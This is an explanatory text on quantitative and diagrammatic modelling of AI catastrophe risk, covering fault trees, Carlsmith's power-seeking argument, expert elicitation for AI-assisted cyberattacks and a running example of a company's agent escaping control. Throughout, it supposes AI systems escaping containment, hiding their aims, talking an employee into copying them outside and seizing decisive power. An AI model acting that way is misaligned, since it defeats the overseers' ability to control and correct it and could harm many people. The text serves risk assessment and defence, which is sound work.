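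There is no consensus on which diagram suits which kind of AI risk. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, warn that two groups may model the same scenario with different diagrams and then struggle to compare the results. Still, the workshop participants leaned towards using several models for different purposes rather than looking for a single best one.

### Diagrams drawn for AI catastrophe

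*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* combines a fault tree with an influence diagram. Barrett and Baum call their model ASI-PATH. All its scenarios begin with a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself, a process they call takeoff. The top event is a major global catastrophe, and an AND gate below it joins two branches. In one, the resulting superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough power to dominate the world. In the other, its actions are unsafe. Each branch has three conditions:

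| The AI gains a decisive advantage | The AI's actions are unsafe |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence by this route is possible | People fail to make its goals safe |
| Someone creates a seed AI | The AI does not make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters it |

In the diagram, all six conditions are necessary, so preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. But nobody can change whether superintelligence is possible, and experts disagree about whether an AI would improve its own goals or could be deterred. That leaves three conditions that people can plan to work on: the creation of the seed AI, its containment and the safety of its goals.

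The result also depends on Barrett and Baum's moral assumption that it isn't inherently catastrophic for humanity to lose control of its own destiny. They say this assumption is contestable and don't advocate it. Anyone who counts a lasting loss of control as a catastrophe would delete the right-hand column, and with it half of the ways to prevent the top event.

Below the six conditions, the tree divides into alternatives. A seed AI might have a new design or copy a human brain. Copying a brain requires scanning it, turning the scan into a digital representation and running the simulation, so a failure at any of these steps would stop that route. The part about making the AI's goals safe has three approaches: mathematical proof before launch, training during takeoff, and anything else. Each approach can fail for any of five reasons, including a mistaken theory, a faulty implementation and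 interference by an adversary. Each failure can occur before or during takeoff, which makes 30 boxes at the bottom of the tree.

Black rectangles represent five interventions: review boards for risky research, encouragement of safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and the use of some AIs to restrain others. Arrows connect each intervention to the boxes it could influence. Review boards have a separate arrow to every kind of seed AI, because they might be good at supervising a large, dedicated project but poor at supervising an AI that emerged from existing networks. Encouraging safety research has 30 arrows, one for each box at the bottom of the goal-safety part. The model contains no probabilities, so it shows what an intervention is supposed to affect but not by how much.

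The part about containment shows how easy it is to choose the wrong gate. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails "if takeoff limits fail or if superintelligence containment fails". In the next sentence, they restate this as the AI taking off *and* nobody containing the result. With OR, both safeguards would have to hold, whereas with AND either would be enough. Their definition of containment supports AND, since the AI gains its advantage only if neither safeguard stops it. Elsewhere they deliberately mark two gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knows, for instance, whether safe goals require measures both before and during takeoff or only at one of those times. These marks show researchers what they need to find out before anyone can say which safeguards are optional.

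ASI-PATH covers in detail how a dangerous AI could come to exist, but very little of what happens to the world afterwards. Michael Aird's causal diagrams, drawn in 2020 for Convergence Analysis, are about dangerous technology in general and include these later steps. In them, people develop hazardous information, such as a method for making a pathogen. The information spreads, somebody uses it, and a first harmful event follows. Civilisation then collapses, which leads to existential catastrophe.

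Aird's most useful addition is three arrows that skip steps. The developers might use the information themselves, without it spreading first. An accident during research might cause harm before anyone uses the results deliberately. The first harmful event might lead to existential catastrophe without a distinct period of collapse.

With the three shortcuts, there are six routes from development to catastrophe. Only two involve the spread of information, so stricter rules on publication would do nothing about the other four. Similarly, seed banks would help survivors rebuild after a collapse, but they would be no use in a catastrophe that happened without one. Aird counts measures to stop an AI escaping by accident as ways of preventing research accidents, so the escape in the running example would take the second shortcut. His diagrams attach interventions to steps, like the black rectangles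 in ASI-PATH, but sort them by timing into those that prevent the first harm, those that limit the damage and those that improve the odds of recovery. He didn't design the diagrams for feedback loops, slow catastrophes or numerical estimates.

The largest of the three models maps disagreements as well as events. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) extends an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main points of dispute about AI risk. The project's team reviewed the literature, consulted experts, and put the result into software that can also accept probabilities. Because the map is so big, it consists of modules that each contain a smaller diagram:

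1. Analogies and general beliefs about intelligence
2. Routes to high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people)
3. How quickly and smoothly AI would improve
4. Whether training could produce a system that pursues a goal of its own
5. The effects of different kinds of safety research
6. Ways in which things could go wrong

Much of the model's argument is in the links between its modules. In the model, misaligned high-level AI arises only if people build high-level AI, haven't aligned it in advance, and can't correct its behaviour as they go along. Whether they can correct it depends partly on how fast AI improves, since faster progress leaves less time to notice and fix a problem, and partly on whether the AI hides its aims. A sceptic who expects slow progress can therefore trace how that belief lowers the risk, and a colleague who disagrees can see whether they differ about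 speed or something else.

The diagram ends in two kinds of catastrophe. In one, a single AI or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it disastrously. In the other, many AI systems gradually acquire influence until people can no longer change course. The first can also happen when an AI does exactly what its operators want, if their aims are bad enough.

Arrows in this model mean that information about one box should change the estimate for another. Some are causal, but many aren't. For example, evidence about human evolution might change someone's view of how quickly AI could improve, though nobody can change how humans evolved. The map is good for locating disagreements, but a reader using it to choose where to intervene first needs to check that the relevant arrow is causal. The team also acknowledged that the model's logic was more black and white than they thought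 justified, and that it ignored the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control.

### Searching without a familiar story

Barrett and Baum took the structure of ASI-PATH from published work, and the MTAIR team started from existing debates. Wisakanto and colleagues worry that this habit leads people to assess the same well-known dangers repeatedly. Their framework adapts probabilistic risk assessment, the approach that the *Reactor Safety Study* applied to nuclear accidents. The assessor starts with the properties of the AI system and asks what each could lead to. These properties, or "aspects", come in four categories:

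- Capabilities, such as planning
- Domain knowledge, such as expertise in biochemistry
- Affordances, meaning the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access
- Impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and ecosystems that could suffer

A taxonomy divides the categories into narrower groups and eventually into individual hazards. The assessor then examines the aspects in three ways. The first is to raise one aspect to the highest level that seems plausible for the system, keep the others fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this "bottleneck analysis", although the bottleneck here is a property of the system and not a step in a pathway. The assessor can also apply this analysis to changes in society. If society became much worse at telling truth from falsehood, an AI with today's abilities might suddenly be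 able to do far more damage.

The assessor also considers harm from competence, where a system succeeds at something nobody wanted, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something people relied on it to do. Some of the worst cases could combine the two, as when a system plans well but misunderstands the side effects of its plan. Standard tests are better at catching incompetence, but Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from competence.

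Finally, the assessor looks for pairs of aspects that are more dangerous together than apart. Larger combinations matter as well. The framework's example is a system with strong logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access, which could plan attacks that would be impossible if it lacked any of the three. There are far too many larger combinations to check one by one, so the framework uses lists of known and imagined threats instead.

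An assessor at the invented company might begin by assuming that the agent is as persuasive as anyone could plausibly expect but has no more access than before. The agent might then talk an employee into copying it to an outside computer, which would take it from step 2 to step 4 without step 3. Nothing in the engineer's original remark suggested adding this shortcut to the diagram.

Jackson and colleagues call the framework "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of them, so their verdict isn't independent. A better test would be to give the same AI system to two teams, one with the taxonomy and one without, and count the plausible hazards each finds. The framework's designers say it is impossible to list all the ways AI could cause harm, and they tell assessors to add hazards of their own to the lowest levels of the taxonomy.

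### How anyone could know that a diagram is complete

With the persuaded employee added to the fault tree, preventing steps 3 and 5, or steps 3 and 6, no longer rules out the harm, even though both pairs were path sets in the original diagram. The algebra was correct, but the directors could not have seen this problem from the diagram.

Barrett and Baum guard against missing routes with boxes for "other" kinds of seed AI, "other" failures and so on. If the company added an "other" box beside the two routes in its fault tree, none of the eight pairs would still be a path set. Step 7 alone and step 8 alone would be the only path sets left, because those safeguards don't depend on how the AI got out. That would be informative for the directors, but no manager can put a team in charge of "other". The box also wouldn't help if the mistake were higher up the tree. For example, an agent might kill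 people without escaping, through systems it runs for the company's customers, and containment wouldn't prevent that.

Another precaution is to divide the possibilities by whether they have a given property. For example, a takeoff either leaves people time to intervene or it doesn't, so those two branches cover every takeoff. Somebody still has to think of what belongs inside each branch, though, and could miss something there.

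Two teams could also draw the diagram separately and use the overlap to estimate how many pathways both have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one team finds 20 pathways, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all pathways are equally easy to find. Teams that have read the same books will find more of the same pathways and so underestimate how many they have missed.

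Jackson and colleagues know of no objective standard for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, despite its established catalogues and long record of attacks, and loss of control has no history to check against. They infer that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can still help a company find its most dangerous known pathway or compare two safeguards, but a regulator can't use it to confirm that the risk is below an agreed limit, because a missing pathway could push the total above it. A missing pathway can also change how safeguards compare, as when restricting the agent's access looks like a better investment because nobody has thought of the persuaded employee.

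## Putting probabilities on the steps

The fault tree in the running example lists the combinations of steps that end in a million deaths, but the company's directors also need to know how likely those combinations are. A one in ten chance would justify stopping work on the agent, but a one in ten million chance probably would not.

Numbers also make claims easier to check. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a prediction of a "significant" rise in damage is very hard to prove wrong. If modellers predict a tenfold rise and the next year's losses look normal, they know something needs revising.

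### The arithmetic of the running example

The chance that every step in a pathway happens is the product of the chances of the steps, as long as each chance takes the earlier steps as given. This is the chain rule. For route one, in which the agent escapes by itself, the calculation is:

```
P(1, 2, 3 and 4) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)
```

The vertical bar means "given". The rule holds however closely the steps are connected, because any connection between them goes into the conditional chances.

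For two alternative routes, A and B, the analyst adds the chances and subtracts the overlap, which would otherwise count twice:

```
P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
```

If the routes are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the probability of the other, the probability that both happen is P(A) × P(B). With several independent routes, a quicker way to find the probability that at least one happens is to multiply the probabilities that each doesn't happen, then subtract the result from 1.

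Suppose the company's analysts settle on these values for the next ten years. All of them are invented.

| Step | Chance, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| 1. A developer trains an agent with a harmful aim | 0.4 |
| 2. Tests miss the aim | 0.5 |
| 3. The agent gets broad access | 0.8 |
| 4. The agent comes to run outside the company's control | 0.2 |
| 5. A thief steals the model | 0.1 |
| 6. The thief loses control of the copy | 0.5 |
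| 7. Containment fails | 0.25 |
| 8. The AI attacks people on a huge scale and nobody protects them in time | 0.2 |

```
Route one:           0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2    = 0.032
Route two:           0.1 × 0.5                = 0.05
Either route:        0.032 + 0.05 − 0.0016    = 0.0804
A million deaths:    0.0804 × 0.25 × 0.2      ≈ 0.004
```

The chance of catastrophe over the ten years is therefore about 0.4%, or one in 250. Both routes share steps 7 and 8, so these steps enter the calculation only once, after the routes have joined. The period also matters, because a 10% chance of theft every year comes to about 65% over ten years, which is a much greater danger than a 10% chance over the whole decade.

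The most common mistake is to estimate a step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The 0.2 for step 4 is the chance of escape for an agent that has a harmful aim, has passed its tests and has broad access. Someone who is asked only "How likely is an agent to escape?" will think of ordinary agents, which have no reason to escape, and might answer one in a hundred. Using 0.01 instead of 0.2 lowers the chance of route one to 0.0016, a twentieth of what it should be.

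### Why the two routes are probably not independent

The figure of 0.0804 is valid only if an escape and a theft are independent. But the same security staff guard against both, and a harmful aim in the model makes step 6 more likely.

Suppose, for example, there is an even chance that the company's security is weak. The chances of steps 4 and 5 are 0.35 and 0.18 with weak security, and 0.05 and 0.02 with strong security. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.1, so each route is as likely as before. But the chance that both disasters happen rises from 0.0016 to about 0.0026, and the chance of at least one falls slightly, from 0.0804 to 0.0794, because the two now tend to happen together when security is weak.

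That difference is tiny. The chance of either route would still be 0.05 even if route one happened only when route two did, and it would be 0.082 if they could never happen together. When each route is unlikely, an analyst can get the connection between them quite wrong without changing the total much.

The connection matters more after an incident. If a thief steals the model, the chance that security is weak rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance of route one from 3.2% to about 5.1%, unless the company improves its security in response.

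Dependencies between the steps on a pathway can matter even more. The analysts gave step 7 a chance of 0.25 however the AI got out, but an agent clever enough to slip past the security staff may be much harder to contain than a copy that a careless thief has lost track of. Suppose containment fails half the time after an escape and a tenth of the time after a theft. The total barely changes, at about 0.42%, but route one's share of it rises from about two fifths to about three quarters. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies like these.

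### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith used the chain rule to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over it. It has six premises, each with a probability that takes the earlier ones as given:

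| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
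| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A change of that size doesn't require a dramatic change of mind about any one premise. For example, raising both 40% figures to 57% would double the product.

Both estimates are more than four years old, so the argument's structure is now more useful than the numbers. Someone who expects AI companies to solve the technical problem will object to the third premise, and someone who expects governments to step in after the first trillion dollars of damage will object to the fifth.

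### Too many stages

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, named the main objection to such estimates the "multiple-stage fallacy". Anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a reasonable-sounding probability. Ten stages at 80% each multiply to only 11%.

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. A 50% chance at each stage gave him an overall chance of about 2%, but he won. His chances at the later stages depended on how he did in the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived the first four is probably much stronger than anyone thought, so his chances in the last two should be well above 50%. People tend not to adjust the later numbers enough, and they are reluctant to write down 98% even when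 that is justified.

The chain rule is correct, so the objection is a warning about the estimates people put into it. A long chain can still produce a high probability. Six stages at 95% each multiply to about 74%, and someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very likely can express that view by assigning high probabilities to Carlsmith's premises.

One way to check for the fallacy is to merge several stages and estimate their combined probability directly. Carlsmith's last three premises multiply to about a 25% chance of existential catastrophe, given that people can build these systems, want to build them, and find safe versions much harder to build. A reader who accepts all three numbers but thinks the combined chance is clearly 60% has inconsistent estimates and needs to work out which to trust.

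Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, try to correct the bias by asking what would have to go right. They describe four ways for humanity to survive:

- Scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- People reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

Humanity is doomed only if all four protections fail, so the chance of doom is the product of each protection's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. "Doom" here includes near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, over a few thousand years, so the results are not comparable with Carlsmith's.

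If each of the four protections has a 90% chance of working, the chance of doom is one in 10,000. At 50% it is about 6%, and at 10% it is about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a pessimist who gives each protection a 5% to 25% chance of working. They report a chance of doom between roughly 24% and 81%, although 0.75⁴ gives a lower end of about 32%.

They argue that ruling out a significant risk requires unreasonable confidence in the ways to survive. To get the risk below one in a thousand, an optimist has to give each protection more than an 82% chance of working, including control of hostile AI systems after everything else has failed. This is a useful challenge to people who have only criticised other people's stories of disaster. But the new framing still has the multiple-stage problem, because the probability of doom is still a product of several numbers. Adding a fifth protection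 with a 50% chance of working would reduce the middle estimate from 6% to 3%.

### Too few routes

The opposite objection is that a single chain leaves out every other way to reach the same result. For example, Carlsmith's premises don't cover people who use an obedient AI to kill millions. If his estimates are right, 5% is a lower limit on the total existential risk from AI. His premises are at least broad enough to cover an AI escaping from any company by any method. The steps in the running example are much narrower, which makes them easier to act on but leaves more routes out of the diagram.

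An analyst could in principle put a probability on the "other" box. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people do this. They used a fault tree of reasons why a car won't start, with six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

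People who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had attributed 39% of failures. Those failures now belonged under "other", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but the second group put it at 14%. A third group saw a tree without the other three named branches and put "other" at 22.7%, when it should have been 61.1%.

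Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing. In another part of the study, people thought a cause was more important when the tree split it into two branches. How an analyst divides a diagram can therefore change the estimates even when nothing is missing.

Car trouble is familiar, and most of the missing causes would have been obvious to anyone who tried to list them. There is little reason to expect people to do better with AI catastrophes, where nobody knows the full tree. If the two routes in the running example cover only half of the real chance that a harmful AI gets outside anyone's control, that chance is about 16% rather than 8%. The risk of a million deaths would then be about 0.8%, assuming containment and protection of the public are as likely to fail as before.

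### Murray's six-step method

Carlsmith supplied his own numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues propose a way of collecting them from experts and linking them to tests of AI systems. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that somebody could estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help.
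4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a test of hacking skill.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that performed at a given level.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation to get a range for the total harm.

The expected annual damage from a type of attack is the product of four quantities that AI might increase: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is then $20 million a year. If AI raised each quantity by a quarter, the damage would more than double, to about $49 million.

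The modellers break down the chance of success further, by stage of the attack. They use the chain rule when every stage must succeed and the rule for alternatives when any one of several methods would work. They also have a rule for cases where trying one method rules out the others, perhaps because a failed attempt would expose the attacker. Two independent methods with a 30% chance each give a 51% chance of success if the attacker can try both, but only 30% if the attacker has to choose one.

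Smaller stages are easier to estimate and show more clearly where AI helps. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the extra detail can make the overall estimate less accurate. An expert who estimates whether a government's hackers will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often they succeed by any method, including ones the modeller hasn't thought of. Once the modeller lists the methods, the estimate leaves out any that aren't on the list. Models of this type normally include a "leak" term to account for causes outside the diagram, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity.

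They rely on experts because data are scarce, so they tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad numbers. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, and the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and used figures for attacks without AI, where experience is a good guide.

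Estimates for attacks that use AI come from a more elaborate procedure. Each expert considers an AI that can solve test problems up to a certain difficulty, then gives a best guess for the quantity, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again.

The final step is to account for the uncertainty in these numbers. In the running example, route two depends on steps 5, 6, 7 and 8, which together give 0.25%. If each of the four values might be half or double the analysts' figure, the answer could be anywhere from 0.016% to 4%. Those extremes require all four values to be wrong in the same direction, so quoting them alone would exaggerate the uncertainty. A Monte Carlo simulation instead draws a random value for each quantity from the range that experts consider plausible, calculates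 the result, and repeats this many times. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each draw from the same expert. This preserves the disagreement between, for example, an expert who is pessimistic about every stage and one who is optimistic about all of them.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), suggested that the procedure could produce usable numbers. Cybersecurity experts put attackers' chance of success at 25% without AI and 40–65% with an AI that could solve all 40 hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark.

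*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended this to complete attacks. It modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and measured the harm in dollars per year. Its indicators were Cybench and BountyBench, the latter containing 40 real software vulnerabilities.

Expert time soon became a constraint. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team used simulated experts, which they created by having the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 imitate five different professional backgrounds. The simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario so that the team could compare their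 estimates with those of the human experts.

The simulation covered the best AI systems of October 2025 and a hypothetical system that could solve every problem in both sets. Compared with no AI, the 2025 systems raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase for amateur phishing. The hypothetical system raised the estimates significantly further. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single quantity explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

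In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell when attackers used AI. The simulated experts said this was because the tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers and might mislead them. That is possible, but the researchers also found a statistical cause. Some of the original estimates had a long tail of very high values, which raised the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, so the average fell even when they thought AI made little difference.

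In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts predicted a much larger rise in total damage, in places more than ten times as large. If the same is true of the other eight scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates for them are far too low.

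The human experts weren't a reliable standard either. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently without taking that figure into account. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average did not always give wider ranges, which suggests that some were overconfident.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results can help set priorities. Setting priorities this way also requires care, because the simulated experts' narrow ranges lowered the estimates more in some scenarios than in others, which could have changed which attacks appear to benefit most from AI.

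### Unsolved problems

The workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported on in September 2026 considered this method alongside others. One unsolved problem is that the quantities in a model are correlated. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so the probabilities at both stages rise together.

The number of possible connections grows quickly with the number of quantities in a model. Five quantities have ten pairs, the eight steps of the running example have 28, and ten quantities have 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. Murray and colleagues improve on this by estimating each stage given the previous one and the AI's test score. They still leave out the connection between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks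 would presumably attract more people. But each added connection is another number to estimate, and the uncertainty in it may cancel out the benefit of including it. Jackson and colleagues treat this as an argument for keeping models small.

Jackson and colleagues regard many current estimates as lower bounds because the estimates leave out some scenarios. Setting the leak term to zero likewise makes the estimate for a single scenario a lower bound. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates the contribution of rare but enormous losses, because they ask experts about average damage.

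A model that omits some pathways to harm can still overestimate the risk. The cyberattack models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders do nothing new in response. Better safeguards or defences would reduce the damage. An estimate is a lower bound only if it doesn't overstate the risk from the pathways it includes, and nobody has shown that for these models.

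The hardest problem is checking the results. An insurer can compare a model of flood damage with records of past floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, which the models are meant to help prevent. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, sources disagree widely about the damage and seldom record whether the attackers used AI. Using AI to simulate experts adds another difficulty, because it may share the flaws of the systems it is judging.

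Modellers can partly check their estimates. They can change one value at a time to see where a mistake would affect the answer. They can also test individual steps. In one kind of trial, some novice hackers get an AI's help with a challenge and others don't, and researchers compare the difference in results with the threat model's estimate. The company in the running example could test step 2 by deliberately training agents with harmful aims and counting how many its tests catch. That would give the 0.5 some evidence behind it, although a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

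A figure like 0.402% would therefore be far too precise. The workshop participants thought it more realistic to combine several weak sources of evidence and aim for the right order of magnitude. In Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, assessors choose a broad band of likelihood instead of an exact probability. The running example might fall in the band between one in a thousand and one in a hundred.

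Jackson and colleagues also argue that agreement about what to do may matter more than an accurate total. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage and still rank three interventions in the same order. They recommend building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and looking for conclusions that hold across them.

In the running example, suppose a second team of analysts thinks the public is much easier to protect, and gives step 8 a chance of 0.02 instead of 0.2. Their total is ten times lower, but the change lowers the probability of both routes by the same factor, so the two teams will still agree about which route is more dangerous and which measures against the escape or the theft would help most.

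The ranking of the routes can also change while the total barely moves. When the chance of failed containment depended on how the AI got out, the total rose only from 0.40% to 0.42%, but the escape replaced the theft as the more dangerous route. Two teams could therefore report almost the same overall risk and give the directors opposite advice about which route to close first, so they need to compare their rankings as well as their totals.

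## Choosing which arrows to break

An intervention point is a step or arrow in the diagram that somebody could make less likely or less damaging. Identifying one doesn't settle what anyone should do there. In the running example, step 3 is an intervention point because managers decide whether the agent gets broad access. They could refuse access, delay it, or grant it for one task at a time.

The directors can use minimal path sets to identify which steps they would have to prevent. But few measures prevent a step altogether, and no company can pay for every measure that might help, so the directors need a way to compare partial measures.

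### Six tests for an intervention point

Three of the tests determine how much risk a measure removes. The analyst asks what share of the total risk passes through the point, how much of that share the measure would stop, and how much of what it stops would then find another way to the same harm. Multiplying the answers gives the reduction:

```
risk removed = total risk × share passing through the point
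               × fraction stopped × fraction with no way round
```

The other tests are about whether anyone will get that reduction in practice. Somebody has to be able to check that the measure works. Staff can easily check a block on outside connections by trying to send a file through it, but a manager's promise to be careful is harder to check. The measure also has to last as long as the danger does. A filter that stops this year's agents may not stop next year's, and a rule may lapse as soon as a competitor pulls ahead. The last test is how much the company has to give up, in useful work as well as money.

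### Two measures compared

Suppose the directors can afford one of two measures. They could block every channel through which an agent's accounts might send the model's files to outside computers, which would close route one completely. Or they could pay for agreements and drills with computing companies that halve the chance that containment fails, from 25% to 12.5%. With the invented probabilities from the previous section, the results are:

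```
Neither measure:              0.0804 × 0.25  × 0.2  ≈ 0.40%
Route one closed:             0.05   × 0.25  × 0.2  = 0.25%
Containment failures halved:  0.0804 × 0.125 × 0.2  ≈ 0.20%
Both measures:                0.05   × 0.125 × 0.2  ≈ 0.13%
```

Halving the chance of step 7 halves the total risk, because both routes pass through that step. Closing route one removes only about 38% of the risk, because the thief is still free to act.

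Together, the two measures reduce the risk by less than the sum of their separate effects. Separately, they remove about 0.15 and 0.20 percentage points, so subtracting both would leave a risk of 0.05%. The risk with both in place is actually 0.13%, because blocking the channel already prevents some of the disasters that better containment would stop. A company that buys several measures should therefore work out the value of each one given the others.

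The remaining tests complicate the choice:

| Test | Closing route one | Halving failures of containment |
|---|---|---|
| Ways round it | The agent talks an employee into copying it | The agent kills people through systems it runs for customers, without escaping |
| Checking that it works | Staff can try to send a dummy file out | Drills help, but nobody can rehearse with a real escaped AI |
| How long it lasts | Until managers want agents to have more freedom | As long as many other organisations keep their promises |
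| Cost | Slower work by the company's agents | Money, and the cooperation of computing companies and governments |

The ranking is also easy to reverse. If the drills cut containment failures by a third instead of a half, they leave a risk of about 0.27%, and closing route one is the better choice. The drills are better only if they prevent at least 38% of these failures.

A lower chance of theft has the same effect. If the chance over ten years is 2% instead of 10%, most of the danger comes from the agent, so closing route one leaves less risk (0.05%) than halving containment failures (0.10%). The ranking changes when the chance of theft falls to about 6%.

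It also changes if an escaped agent is harder to contain than a stolen copy. If containment fails 50% of the time after an escape and 10% after a theft, as in the earlier example, closing route one leaves a risk of about 0.10%, while halving containment failures leaves about 0.21%.

Most mistakes in the diagram would strengthen the case for containment over closing a single route. Suppose an agent that finds the channel blocked turns to an employee instead, and that this works 5% of the time. Closing route one then leaves a risk of 0.29%, not 0.25%. Or suppose, as before, that missing routes double the total risk to about 0.8%. Closing route one would reduce it to roughly 0.65%, and halving failures of containment would reduce it to 0.4%. Containment does more here because it doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the route in advance.

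This exercise helps to identify which facts matter. The directors need to know whether theft is more or less likely than 6%, and whether a clever agent is much harder to contain than a stolen copy. They don't need to settle the chance in step 8, because it doesn't affect the ranking. They can't learn either fact from the arithmetic, and they can't learn from it whether the company is able to halve containment failures, which depend largely on other people. When the inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of two, a gap between 0.25% and 0.20% is too small to justify a choice, and the directors would do better to choose by cost and by how well they can check the result.

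### Bottlenecks in cyberattacks

The word "bottleneck" can mean a step that many pathways share, such as step 7, or a step that is hard to pass. Security analysts more often mean the second, because a step that is hard for attackers already protects victims without any effort by defenders. That protection disappears if AI makes the step easy.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to find such stages. They were dissatisfied with ordinary tests of hacking skill, because a hospital or bank can't use an AI's high score at taking software apart to decide whether to buy better alarms or train its staff.

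They began with records of past breaches and more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. From these they chose seven kinds of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and exploiting unreported software flaws. They divided each attack into the same seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious tool), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and carrying out the attacker's goal.

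To find out which stages were hard, the researchers asked ten of Google's security experts about 13 notorious attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. For each stage, the experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google specialist would need to repeat that stage without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

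Weaponisation was the most expensive stage, at about 36% of the cost of an attack on average, followed by reconnaissance at 19%, while installation accounted for only about 3%. These averages are fragile because they come from 13 attacks, and each expert looked at only two in detail. For example, the final stage cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 if the SolarWinds espionage campaign is excluded.

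The researchers then tested an AI model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 50 unpublished hacking challenges that matched the bottlenecks. It could issue up to 30 commands per challenge, and it solved 11, most of them easy or of medium difficulty:

| Skill | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
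| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the early-2025 model they tested could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. That judgement does not cover later models, but their advice to defenders has lasted better. They recommend that defenders check whether they would notice an intruder who already has access. Most tests of AI hacking had concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities, but this model did best at staying hidden, which matters most after an intruder has got in. The researchers also suggest comparing defences by how much cost each one adds for an attacker who uses AI.

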